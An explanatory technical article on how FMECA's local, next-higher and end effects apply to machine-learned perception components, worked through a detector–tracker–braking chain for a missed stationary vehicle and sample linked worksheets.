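# Local, next-higher and end effects of machine-learning component failures in FMECA

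## The three effect levels and what changes when a component is learned

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is a reliability engineering method. An analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail, works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system, and ranks the results by severity and likelihood. Without the ranking, the method is called FMEA. The main purpose of both is to find dangerous failures while the design can still change.

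The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page for its own projects, traces the method to a US military procedure of November 1949. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a US defence information centre, credits NASA, but NASA opened in 1958, so this cannot be right if the 1949 date is correct. The classic definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers know as MIL-STD-1629A.

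In that standard, a failure mode is the way a failure appears to an observer, such as a valve that stays shut. The failure cause is the reason for it, such as a physical or chemical process, a design defect, or a part used in the wrong application. In the Reliability Analysis Center's transistor example, a crack in the silicon die is the mechanism, and the resulting open circuit is the mode because it is observable from outside.

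A failure effect is what the mode does to the operation, function or status of an item. The Department of Defense sorts effects by where they land:

- The local effect falls on the item under analysis.
- The next-higher effect falls on the items one indenture level up.
- The end effect falls on the highest indenture level, which is the whole system.

An indenture level is a layer in the breakdown of the system, from the complete machine down to its simplest parts.

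The standard includes a block diagram of an air compressor set. Three-phase electric power feeds a motor, which passes torque at 3,510 revolutions a minute to a compressor, which puts out high-pressure air. The diagram also shows sensors, a pressure relief and an automatic shutdown. The following example is based on that diagram but does not appear in the standard. If a winding inside the motor breaks, the local effect is that the winding carries no current. The next-higher effect is that the motor delivers no torque, and the end effect is that the set delivers no compressed air.

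If the analyst starts from the motor instead, "no torque", which was an effect earlier, becomes the failure mode. There is little to add as a local effect, and the Department of Defense accepts that the local effect may be the failure mode itself. The next level up is the complete set, so the next-higher effect and the end effect are the same. The same event's label therefore depends on which item the analyst is analyzing.

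ECSS, a cooperative body that includes the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry, makes this a rule in its standard *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* (2009). The end effects from an analysis at one level become the failure modes of the analysis one level higher, and the lower-level failure modes become their causes.

### Rules that decide what goes in the effect columns

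Before filling in any rows, the analyst writes down ground rules. The Department of Defense requires these rules to name the approach and the lowest level of analysis, and to define failure for each item in terms of performance and allowable limits. Failure is easy to define for a motor, which has a required speed in revolutions per minute and a tolerance, but much harder to define for a trained model.

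The analyst then treats each failure as the only one in the system, so when the motor fails, everything else is assumed to work as designed. This limits the amount of analysis, but the Department of Defense makes exceptions. If a failure is undetectable, the analyst also considers the effect of a second failure. If the item is a safety device or a backup, the analyst also assumes the conditions that call for it, because a relief valve stuck shut does no harm until the pressure rises. The analyst must mark any end effect that requires two failures on the worksheet. ECSS excludes combinations of failures. The UK Ministry of Defence lists analysing failures one by one among the method's weaknesses, since it can miss important combinations.

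Severity follows the worst potential consequence, in four categories:

| Category | Name | What the failure may cause |
|---|---|---|
| I | Catastrophic | Death, or loss of the aircraft, ship or other weapon system |
| II | Critical | Severe injury, or major damage; system damage at this level loses the mission |
| III | Marginal | Minor injury, or minor damage; system damage at this level delays or degrades the mission |
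| IV | Minor | No injury or damage, but unscheduled maintenance or repair |

(The UK Ministry of Defence guidance describes the standard's classes as running from 1 to 5. The standard itself has only these four.)

Severity reflects the "worst potential" outcome, so if a missed car can lead to a fatal collision, the miss belongs in Category I, even if nearly all such misses are harmless. The criticality ranking accounts for how often the collision follows. Under ECSS, the analyst assigns severity as though existing compensating provisions, such as backups, were absent, and records redundancy with a letter after the severity number.

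Severity also affects how deep the analysis goes. One Department of Defense guideline is to set the lowest indenture level at the lowest level where items fall in severity Category I or II. By that guideline, an object detector in a car needs its own rows rather than being covered by a row for "perception".

A supplier who sells a detector may not know what vehicle it will end up in. When the effects on higher levels are unknown, the Department of Defense has the analyst classify the failure by its effect on the level under analysis. This is a sensible way to complete the paperwork, but it leaves the end-effect column, the most important one, for someone else to fill in.

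### Hardware, functions and software

An analyst can begin an FMECA with a hardware approach or a functional one. In the hardware approach, the analyst lists physical items from drawings and schematics, asks how each can fail, and usually works upward from the parts. In the functional approach, they list what each item has to deliver, ask how each output can go wrong, and usually work from the top down. Analysts often combine the two approaches for complex systems.

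The hardware approach can use records of how similar parts have failed. For one type of bipolar transistor, the Reliability Analysis Center attributes 57% of failures to excessive leakage between emitter and base, 34% to a low breakdown voltage and 9% to an open circuit. Neural networks have no comparable records. A hardware analysis makes sense for the processor that runs the network, but the network itself consists of perhaps millions of numerical weights, and no drawing shows what each weight does or how its "failure" would appear on the road. The network's missed detections also depend on what is in front of the camera, so failure percentages measured in one city may not hold in another.

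That leaves the functional approach, and here the 1980 standard is more useful than one might expect. The Department of Defense gives a checklist of typical failure conditions against which the analyst examines every output. It translates to an object detector with little strain, though the translation here is an illustration:

- Loss of output: an object is present but the detector does not report it.
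- Intermittent operation: the report of a parked car comes and goes from one camera frame to the next.
- Premature operation: the detector reports an object before there is one.
- Failure to cease operation: the report persists after the pedestrian has left.
- Degraded output: the object is in the report, but in the wrong place or under the wrong label.

However, the standard's scope contains the sentence "This standard does not apply to software." A trained detector runs as software, so applying these definitions to one means using them outside that scope.

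The borrowing has good precedent. The Reliability Analysis Center lists software specifications among the things an analyst needs for a functional analysis. ECSS requires the functional approach for software at every level and for complex integrated circuits. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, processes and human action in any combination. One of its worked examples is the software of a blood sugar calculator.

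The 1980 Department of Defense standard has also been withdrawn, apparently on 4 August 1998, according to a standards retailer that lists no successor. The withdrawal has limited effect. According to the Defense Standardization Program's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, cancellation notices are instructions to Defense Department staff, who may no longer use the document for procurement without a waiver. The standard's vocabulary is still in use, and the UK Ministry of Defence still shows a worked example, for a ship's ballast tanks, with column headings based on the standard.

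Current practice consistently includes local and end effects but varies on the level between them. A draft procedure from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses all three levels, calling them local, next higher and mission level. Goddard also has a current handbook for the method, *GSFC-HDBK-8004* (2024). ECSS asks for only two effects in each analysis, one on the item and one on the product under study. The middle level reappears when engineers link analyses at successive levels, because the end effects from one analysis are used in the analysis above it. ECSS reconfirmed its standard in June 2023, so it remains current. In the IEC standard, the clause on effects is titled "Identify local and final effects of failure modes", and the scope refers to effects "both locally and globally". IEC gives that edition a stability date of 2029.

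### When the component has learned its behaviour

A simple driving system might have four items. An object detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, lists the objects in each camera frame and their positions. A tracker links these detections over time, combining a hundred detections of one car into a single record of its position, speed and history. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and the brakes slow the car when the plan requires it.

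Two road-vehicle standards bear on whether a missed car counts as a failure of the detector. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, such as a broken solder joint or a corrupted value in memory. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the function as designed is not good enough for the situation. It calls such a limit of capability a performance insufficiency, and the circumstance on the road that exposes it a triggering condition.

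A detector can miss a lorry lying on its side even when the processor is working properly, the weights are the ones the developers released, and the arithmetic is correct. In an ordinary deployment, it will miss the lorry again if given the same frame. Perhaps the training images contained very few overturned lorries. The word "fault" hardly fits this miss, because nothing is in an abnormal condition. If some of the weights are corrupted in memory, the detector may miss the same lorry, but in that case the cause is a fault.

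This distinction is not always clear. ISO 26262 also covers systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design and development, and a badly assembled training set is arguably such a mistake. Whether a missed detection counts as a failure depends largely on what the developers specified. If the specification requires the component to detect every vehicle within 80 metres, a miss at 50 metres violates it, but if it requires the component to detect 99 vehicles in every 100, a single miss is within the allowable limits and is not a failure.

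If an analyst copies the 99-in-100 figure into the ground rules' definition of failure, the worksheet will have no row for a single missed vehicle, even if that miss kills someone. It is better to define failure for each object ("vehicle present, not reported") and account for the rate when estimating likelihood.

The choice between the two ISO standards matters less for the effect columns than it first appears. A failure mode is what an observer would notice, and an observer would notice the same missing lorry in both cases, so only the cause recorded in the row differs. The Department of Defense never confined the method to broken parts either. Its definition of a failure cause includes design defects, and its severity categories apply to the consequences of "design error or item failure".

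Using a learned component does change how visible a failure is. A stopped motor is hard to overlook, but a detector that misses a car still returns a validly formatted list, and an empty list looks the same whether or not the road is empty. Unless something else in the vehicle warns the operator, the missed detection fits the standard's definition of an undetectable failure. The exception to the single-failure rule then applies, and the analyst must also ask what happens if, for example, a separate emergency braking system fails too.

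### Downstream is not the same as higher

The "next higher" effect is defined by the next higher *indenture level*, and indenture describes which items contain which others. The Reliability Analysis Center makes this plainer by calling the middle level the "next higher assembly". In most designs the tracker does not contain the detector, so the effect on the tracker does not belong under "next higher", even though the detector feeds it data.

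The same mistake is easy to make with the air compressor. The motor drives the compressor block, so the compressor block is downstream of the motor. But that drawing shows both as blocks inside one compressor set, so the item above the motor is the set.

Here is the driving system under one plausible breakdown, in which the vehicle consists of a perception subsystem, a planner and brakes:

| Item | Next item downstream | Next item up in the breakdown |
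|---|---|---|
| Detector | Tracker | Perception subsystem |
| Tracker | Planner | Perception subsystem |
| Planner | Brakes | Vehicle |

The detector and the tracker are siblings. In no row do the two right-hand columns agree.

The two readings can put different entries in the same column for the same failure, although a miss that harms the tracker will often harm the perception subsystem as well. Many trackers carry an object forward for a short while after the detections stop, by extrapolating from its last known speed. Suppose the detector loses a car for three frames and the tracker bridges the gap. Downstream, the effect is that the tracker is running on old data and its position estimate is drifting. One level up, there may be no effect worth recording apart from a small position error, because the list of objects that leaves the perception subsystem still contains the car.

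Part of the confusion comes from the drawings. The Department of Defense asks for a functional block diagram that shows both the flow between blocks and the hardware indenture, with item numbers that follow the breakdown. The arrows are easier to see than the numbers. The breakdown is also less obvious for software. A motor sits inside a physical housing, whereas the boundary of a "perception subsystem" is largely a decision about how to organise the code, the teams or the contracts. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that the analysis needs a hierarchical drawing of the system, which the analyst usually has to make before starting.

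The analyst's choice of subsystem boundaries affects the result more than the definitions suggest. If the analyst redraws the same vehicle with the tracker inside the planning subsystem, without changing any code, the perception subsystem now outputs raw detections. The car is missing from these for three frames, so the next-higher effect changes from almost nothing to a missing car.

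## A missed stationary vehicle: from detector to tracker to braking to collision

A tracker can bridge a detection gap of three frames, but a long enough gap ends in a crash. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) worked out how long that gap is for a car approaching a stationary vehicle, which is about the simplest dangerous situation on a road. Krzysztof Czarnecki works at the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima at DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier.

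They start from a shortcoming of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard connects a weakness in a component to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as a failure to brake. But it has no way to describe errors that do harm only when they repeat, and object detectors make such errors. One missed frame delays braking by a moment at most, and the car makes up for it by braking slightly harder afterwards. If the misses go on for several seconds, the car may not have enough distance left to stop.

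STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) treats errors as sequences in time. A hazardous error pattern is a set of error sequences at one component, for example "at least 19 missed frames during the approach". A hazardous behaviour pattern is a set of behaviour sequences for the vehicle, for example "at least 1.97 seconds without braking". These patterns generalise the "hazardous misperception patterns" that *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses in a template for safety arguments about perception. One example pattern in that paper covers every drive in which the detector misses something within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

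STEAM also sorts the circumstances of a drive by whether they affect the sensor's input and whether they affect the harm. An obstacle in the lane affects both. Its colour affects only a camera's input, and road friction affects only the harm when the car fails to brake in time. An analyst can therefore work out how bad a braking failure would be before knowing anything about the detector. The MoSAFE procedure (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) does this first and then traces the failure back to the component.

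### What each part passes on

The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the stationary vehicle is 117.5 m ahead. The car should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m behind the vehicle. Stopping from 15 m/s at that rate takes 112.5 m and 15 seconds, so braking has to begin at once. The brakes can slow the car at up to 8 m/s². The detector produces ten frames a second, or 150 over the whole approach.

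The model of the detector includes its sensor. In each frame it outputs a single number, which is the distance to the vehicle or, if it finds nothing, its maximum range. A missed detection is therefore a frame in which it outputs the maximum range although the vehicle is closer.

Working trackers often use a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with new measurements. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simplified tracker models only the rule for dropping an object. It keeps reporting the true distance until the detector has found nothing for *c* frames in a row, and then it reports the maximum range too. (In their text, the track ends after *c* empty frames, but their equation checks *c* + 1. The equation matches their later test, where *c* is 9 and the track survives nine misses.) A single new detection restores the track immediately.

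The braking policy stands in for planning and control. It takes the distance *d* from the tracker and the car's speed *v*, and calculates how hard the car must brake to stop 5 m short:

required braking = *v*² / (2 × (*d* − 5))

If the result is between 1 and 8 m/s², the car brakes at that rate. If the result is higher, it brakes at 8 m/s². If the result is below 1 m/s², the car does not brake, and if it is travelling at less than 15 m/s, it accelerates, at 1 m/s² in this example.

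When the tracker loses the vehicle, *d* jumps to the maximum range, the required braking drops below 1, and the car releases its brakes and speeds up. This is the right response on an empty road, so the policy has not malfunctioned.

| Part | Output while the detector finds the vehicle | Output during a long run of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Distance to the vehicle | Maximum range, from the first missed frame |
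| Tracker | Distance to the vehicle | Distance to the vehicle for *c* frames, then maximum range |
| Braking policy | Braking at 1 m/s² | Braking for *c* more frames, then none |
| Car | Stops 5 m short | Closes in too fast and may run out of road |

A run of *c* or fewer misses changes the tracker's input but not its output, so the effect goes no further. In FMECA terms, the tracker's memory is a compensating provision. The table follows the flow of data, so an analyst still has to sort its rows into indenture levels before any of this can go on a worksheet.

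### How long the car can go without braking

The analysis starts at the end of the chain, with the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima switch the braking off for chosen periods and calculate whether the car hits the stationary vehicle and, if so, at what speed. They convert impact speed into the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Higher numbers are worse, the reverse of the Department of Defense's categories.

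| Worst possible outcome | Impact speed | Total time without braking |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | none | under 1.97 s |
| S0 | up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

The last figure, 7.83 seconds, is simply the time the car needs to cover 117.5 m at 15 m/s without ever braking.

The severity classes come from crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants of the striking car, so they leave out anyone in the vehicle it hits. The conversion is also cautious, because it assumes that the car's sudden change of speed, which injures the occupants, equals the impact speed. That is about right for hitting a lorry, but if the two vehicles weigh the same, the real change is about half the impact speed.

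Each row gives the worst outcome of an interruption of that length, and most interruptions of the same length do less harm. In one example, braking stops twice, for a total of 4 seconds. The first interruption starts 2.6 seconds into the approach and lasts 1.9 seconds, after which the car needs to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The second lasts 2.1 seconds, after which even full braking cannot prevent a collision, and the car hits the stationary vehicle at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds ends in an impact at the same speed.

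Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention a formula for the shortest interruption that produces a given impact speed, but leave it out. For most of the table it is easy to recover. Suppose the car has braked as planned down to a speed *u* when the interruption begins. It is on course to stop at 1 m/s², so it is *u*²/2 + 5 metres from the vehicle. It now accelerates at 1 m/s² until it hits the vehicle at speed *v*, covering (*v*² − *u*²)/2 metres on the way. Setting the two distances equal gives *u*² = *v*²/2 − 5, and since the car gains 1 m/s every second, the interruption lasts

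*v* − √(*v*²/2 − 5) seconds.

For an impact at 6 m/s, this gives the published interruption of 2.39 seconds. The interruption begins when the car has slowed to 3.6 m/s and is 11.5 m from the vehicle, and it lasts until the impact. Two shorter interruptions totalling 4 seconds do no more damage because the car brakes harder between them, which makes up for part of their effect.

Below about 5.3 m/s the formula needs an extra term, because the car still has room for some emergency braking before it touches the vehicle. With that braking included, a search for the worst starting moment gives 1.97 seconds for the gentlest possible contact, which again matches the published value. At that starting moment, the car is travelling at about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 m from the vehicle.

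So the dangerous misses in this example come late, when the car is close and already slow. At that point, 20 frames without a track are enough to cause contact. If the detector instead misses the vehicle for the first 50 frames, with no earlier track to fall back on, the car covers 75 m at full speed in those five seconds. It then needs to brake at 3 m/s², which is uncomfortable but well within its limits, and it still stops where it should.

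Weak braking is far less dangerous than interrupted braking. If the car brakes at 14% less than the required rate throughout the approach, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm. Even at half the required rate, the overshoot is under 2 m, with 5 m to spare. The policy recalculates constantly, so it corrects for weak braking as the distance shrinks, but it cannot correct for a vehicle that is missing from its input.

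### Working backwards to the detector

Once the harmful behaviour is defined, the analyst works back towards the sensor one interface at a time, asking which error patterns at each interface would produce the harmful pattern at the next interface downstream. Computer scientists call the complete set of such patterns the weakest precondition, a term from Edsger Dijkstra's work in the 1970s on proving programs correct. "Weakest" means least restrictive, because the set includes every pattern that would produce the result.

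The procedure for a crash of any severity goes like this:

1. At the braking command, the shortest harmful interruption is 1.97 seconds. In steps of 0.1 seconds, rounded down, the harmful pattern is 19 or more steps without braking out of 150.
2. At the tracker's output, every step with a lost track is a step without braking, and in this model nothing else interrupts the braking. The pattern is therefore the same: 19 or more steps with a lost track. (This requires a detector range of more than 117.5 m. At 15 m/s, that is the distance at which the required braking is exactly 1 m/s².)
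3. At the detector's output, the tracker complicates matters, because whether a miss gets through depends on the misses around it. An exact description of the harmful sequences is difficult, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima settle for a larger set that certainly contains them all: 19 or more missed frames, in any arrangement.

This tracker can remove misses but never add any, so 18 missed frames produce at most 18 steps with a lost track, and at most 1.8 seconds without braking. A single 1.8-second interruption is too short to cause a collision even at the worst moment, and several shorter interruptions with the same total length are less dangerous. Fewer than 19 misses in 150 frames therefore cannot cause a collision here.

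A detector can miss a stationary vehicle in most frames without causing a collision if the misses are spread out. Suppose the tracker can absorb nine consecutive misses, and the detector repeatedly finds the vehicle in one frame and misses it in the next nine. Over an approach of 150 frames, the detector misses the vehicle in 135, but the braking never stops. With the same tracker, 29 consecutive misses at the wrong moment are enough for a collision. An ordinary accuracy test would rate the detector with 135 misses very poorly and the one with 29 fairly well. The model assumes that the tracker reports the true distance throughout a gap. A real tracker would have to extrapolate, but the assumption is fairly reasonable for a stationary vehicle.

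For severity S3, Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a frame count of 36 for the braking but 35 for the detector. Their definitions lead to 36, because the 3.57-second limit of S2 contains 35 whole steps and an S3 crash would need at least one more. The detector figure is 35 because the table of detector patterns leaves out this "plus one".

Both figures are probably too high. The formula above reproduces the published limits of 2.29 and 2.76 seconds, but for an impact at 10.3 m/s it gives 3.37 seconds rather than 3.57. A car that stops braking at 6.93 m/s is 29 m from the stationary vehicle. If it then accelerates at 1 m/s², it covers that distance in 3.37 seconds and arrives at 10.3 m/s. The 3.57 looks like a misprint, and the corrected threshold for S3 is 34 frames. A difference of one or two frames matters little in practice, but the statement that fewer than 35 misses can never cause an S3 crash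 is wrong under the model's own assumptions.

The derivation produces a small fault tree, a standard safety engineering diagram of causes and effects, except that each node is a pattern over time instead of a single event. Here the tree is a single chain from missed detections to lost tracks to interrupted braking, but it branches when a part has more than one input that can go wrong. For example, the braking policy also needs the car's own speed. Required braking grows with the square of speed, so reading the speed about 7% too low weakens the braking by 14%. If speed errors and lost tracks are independent and both rare, Czarnecki and Kuwajima add their probabilities and ignore the case where both happen at once. This is standard in fault tree analysis and resembles the FMECA practice of treating failures one by one.

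Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, also derives a model's permissible miss rate from a system-level failure limit. The aircraft system in the paper uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs during taxiing, and warns the crew if they approach one. Pai starts from an allowed failure probability of 4 in 10,000 flights for missed signs, halves it because an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, and from that derives a permissible miss rate for each image.

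A confirmation step between the network and the warning examines 12 images and requires a set number of detections among them, in any order. Like the tracker, this step has a memory, but it counts detections rather than consecutive misses. A detector that finds the sign in every other image might fail one of these checks and pass the other. The requirement on the network therefore depends heavily on the few lines of ordinary code that process its output. Pai treats that code as part of the learned component, whereas an earlier version of the same design put it in the braking controller.

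### How well the model matches a real driving system

The worked example assumes that the tracker's distance and the car's speed reading are perfect whenever a track exists, and that the car reacts without delay when the vehicle is tracked again. A reaction delay extends every interruption, so the 19-frame limit is too high for a real car.

To see how much this matters, Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested a version of the model against WISE-ADS, a complete self-driving software system with a neural lidar detector, a tracker that uses a Kalman filter, and separate planners for behaviour and path. They ran the software in a detailed simulator whose braking closely resembled that of the real car, a 2015 Lincoln MKZ, on a test track. They fitted the model to the software's parameters and added the reaction delays.

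The fitted model gave 7 missed frames as safe. If the tracker already holds the vehicle when the misses begin, it absorbs another 9, which makes 16. The team then intercepted the messages between detector and tracker and deleted the vehicle from 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the moment the model had marked as the worst. They ran each length 100 times. With 23 missed frames there were no collisions, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time. (They give no figures for 25 and 26.)

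The prediction erred on the safe side by at least 7 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute this mainly to the model's assumption that the car accelerates as hard as its settings allow during an interruption, whereas the real software accelerated more gently. The steep rise from no crashes to certain crashes within four frames also supports the idea of a threshold.

The result comes from one scenario with one car, and no crashes in 100 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also base their requirement on the simulator's number rather than the model's. They say developers should limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the time this car takes to stop. The model-based analysis covers only up to 16 misses. For 17 to 23, the claim of safety depends on the simulation, which tested only consecutive misses, and on the model to extend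 that result to scattered misses. Combining the two is reasonable, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that "weakest precondition" might suggest.

The model sped up their search. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, and they estimate that a search with random error sequences would have needed orders of magnitude more. They have also modelled other situations, such as a slower vehicle merging in front, a lead vehicle braking hard, and a failure to yield at a stop sign.

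The most questionable assumption is that a tracker never adds misses. It holds in the model because one detection restores the track, but many real trackers require several detections before they accept an object, to avoid braking for phantoms. For example, a tracker might keep a track through nine consecutive misses but, once the track is lost, need three consecutive detections to restore it. Ten misses in a row would end the track, and eight more, each after two frames with detections, would keep it from returning. The detector would have missed only 18 frames, but the car would have gone at least 25 frames without braking, so the 19-frame guarantee would no longer hold.

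*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports a similar failure in simulations of deliberate interference with a car's lidar. When the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and began emergency braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The 0.4 seconds are not comparable with the 1.97 seconds above, since the car was following moving traffic. But the results suggest that the delay caused by a detection gap includes the time the system takes to accept the vehicle again, and an analyst who borrows the simple tracker model should first check how it handles that step.

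### Why the derivation stops at the neural network

To go one interface further, the analyst would have to describe every sequence of images or lidar scans that makes the network miss the vehicle 19 times. Nobody can write that description for a deep network, because its weights, unlike the tracker's code, contain no rule that an engineer can read. (The same problem blocks the whole derivation in driving systems that consist mostly of neural networks, where the signals between the parts have no readable meaning.)

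So Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive which harmful pattern must be rare, then use testing to estimate how rare it is. They divide the conditions of use by vehicle type, pose, road layout and weather, and estimate the probability of the pattern in each combination from recorded drives. They then multiply each probability by how often that combination occurs in traffic and add up the results. Where they cannot say how often a harmful pattern ends in a crash, they assume that it always does.

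This departs from ISO 21448, under which developers should identify the triggering conditions behind the misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary, because a network may miss a vehicle due to background or image noise that nobody can describe, and the risk estimate requires only the miss rate. They are right about the estimate, but the rate is less help to someone who has to repair the detector. The estimate is also only as good as the division into conditions. A group labelled "lorry, daylight, dry road" can easily have an acceptable average miss rate even if the detector often misses overturned lorries.

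Published applications of MoSAFE by other groups are hard to find. The closest work is *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), which adapts a stopped-car case from Salay and colleagues. In this version, the tracker loses the car after 9 misses in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. Salvi and colleagues ran a public object detector on thousands of road images and grouped the images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality. They excluded two groups in which the detector was unreliable and estimated a miss rate of about 23% per image for the remaining conditions.

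However, these are single images, so they contain no runs of 14 frames to count. Salvi and colleagues therefore assume that every missed stopped car leads to a crash. With a stopped car every 500 m, they estimate 5.1 hazardous misses per 10,000 frames. At their ten frames a second and 40 km/h, that would mean a crash every three and a quarter minutes. This is a valid upper bound, but it ignores the tracker and is too high to show whether the car is safe.

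An analyst also cannot calculate the rate of long runs of misses from the rate of single misses. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a 23% miss rate would produce 14 in a row about once in a billion tries. If a detector that missed a car once kept missing it, the probability would be close to 23%. Real detectors fall somewhere between, and long runs do occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which calculates how hard a car would have to brake because of such misses, includes an object that the detector BEVFusion failed to report for about 16 seconds, longer than the entire approach in the stationary-vehicle example.

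This means that testing requires a lot of data. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examined lidar detectors on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They counted each recording as one independent observation, because frames from the same recording resemble each other. Counted this way, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met any of the error limits they tried. Those limits were for false detections, but the same statistics apply to misses. To show with 95% confidence that a harmful run of misses occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, a tester needs about 3,000 independent approaches without such a run. These approaches cover only one set of conditions, since a limit that holds in clear weather may not hold in rain.

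Patel and Jung also found that developers can cause missed vehicles by filtering out uncertain detections. The filter is meant to stop the car from braking for objects that do not exist, but any correct detection it discards never reaches the planner. When Patel and Jung reused thresholds under new conditions, such as moving from near to far distances, the thresholds that still met the limit on false detections did so by discarding most of the correct ones.

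## Recording the missed-vehicle chain on worksheets

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, the detector misses a stationary vehicle, the tracker drops it, the braking policy releases the brakes, and the car hits the vehicle. An FMECA records such a chain in worksheet rows. The chain has four steps, but the worksheet has only three effect columns. The columns also follow the car's hierarchy of parts and systems, while the chain follows the flow of data, so the analyst must first decide where each step belongs.

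### The worksheet, column by column

The Department of Defense standard has one form for effects and another for criticality. The effects form has these columns:

| Column | What the analyst enters |
|---|---|
| Identification number | A code that follows the breakdown of the system and matches the block diagram |
| Item or function | The name of the part under analysis |
| Function | What the part does, including what it does for the parts it connects to |
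| Failure modes and causes | Each way the output can go wrong, with every probable independent cause |
| Mission phase or operational mode | When the failure happens, as precisely as possible |
| Failure effects (three columns) | Local, next-higher and end effect |
| Failure detection method | How the operator would find out, or "none" |
| Compensating provisions | Design features and operator actions that stop or soften the effect |
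| Severity class | I to IV |
| Remarks | Anything that explains the rest of the row |

The detection column records what the operator would notice when a failure occurs. The Department of Defense classes the possible indications as normal, abnormal or incorrect. When the detector misses a lorry, the operator sees a normal indication, so the analyst enters "none" and applies the rule for undetectable failures.

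If a Category I or II failure stays in the design, the analyst has to justify keeping it in the remarks column, citing design features, tests, inspections and the history of this or similar designs. Inspection does little for a neural network, because nobody can interpret its weights. The history is also short, since each retraining in effect produces a new component, so most of the justification has to come from tests.

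Each indenture level gets its own sheet or group of sheets, and the finished report puts the highest level first. A reader therefore starts at the collision, even if the analyst started at the detector.

### Three linked sheets

Effects that reach a module's output become that module's failure modes on the sheet one level up, which connects the sheets. ECSS also has this rule. For a replaceable module, the Department of Defense asks for a separate analysis of its internals, as if the module were its own system.

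The three worksheets below record the missed vehicle. Their wording and numbering are invented, but the frame counts come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, in which the tracker tolerates nine misses in a row. The car is item 1. Its perception subsystem is 1.1, which contains the detector (1.1.1) and the tracker (1.1.2). The planner is 1.2 and the brakes are 1.3. A letter after the number identifies the failure mode.

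| Column | Detector sheet | Perception sheet | Vehicle sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.1.1-A | 1.1-A | 1-A |
| Item | Object detector | Perception subsystem | Car |
| Function | List the objects in each frame for the tracker | Give the planner a list of tracked objects | Drive and stop without hitting anything |
| Failure mode | No report of a stationary vehicle ahead for 29 frames or more | Stationary vehicle missing from the list for 20 frames or more | No braking for 2 seconds or more with a stationary vehicle ahead |
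| Causes | Too few similar vehicles in the training data; corrupted weights | 1.1.1-A; tracker deletes a good track | 1.1-A; brake fault |
| Phase | Approach at 54 km/h, vehicle already tracked | Same | Same |
| Local effect | Detector's output lacks the vehicle | Planner receives an empty lane | Car speeds up towards the vehicle |
| Next-higher effect | Vehicle missing from the planner's list (1.1-A) | No braking (1-A) | None: top level |
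| End effect | Braking stops; collision | Collision | Collision |
| Detection method | None | None | Driver feels the car speed up |
| Compensating provisions | Tracker holds the vehicle for nine frames | None | Driver brakes |
| Severity | I | I | I |

A reader who starts at 1-A finds 1.1-A among its causes, turns to the perception sheet, and finds 1.1.1-A among the causes there. The reader can trace the chain back up using the same numbers in the next-higher column. Without them, the reader would have to guess whether "degraded tracking" on one sheet and "object missing" on another describe the same event.

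The durations matter as much as the numbers linking the entries. The detector misses the vehicle for 29 frames, but the tracker absorbs nine, leaving 20 at the next level. At ten frames a second, that means two seconds without braking. If a worksheet records only "vehicle not detected", the links still work, but nobody can check whether the lower-level failure lasts long enough to cause the higher-level one.

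The severity is Category I on all three sheets because each failure mode includes the words "or more", which cover runs long enough to be fatal. A run of exactly 29 misses causes a gentle bump at worst. An analyst could split the row by run length and give the shortest runs a lower category.

This is how the four steps end up in three effect columns:

| Step in the data flow | On the detector sheet | On the perception sheet | On the vehicle sheet |
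|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the vehicle | Failure mode and local effect | Cause | Absent |
| Tracker drops the vehicle | Next-higher effect | Failure mode and local effect | Cause |
| Braking policy releases the brakes | First half of the end effect | Next-higher effect | Failure mode |
| Car hits the vehicle | Second half of the end effect | End effect | End effect |

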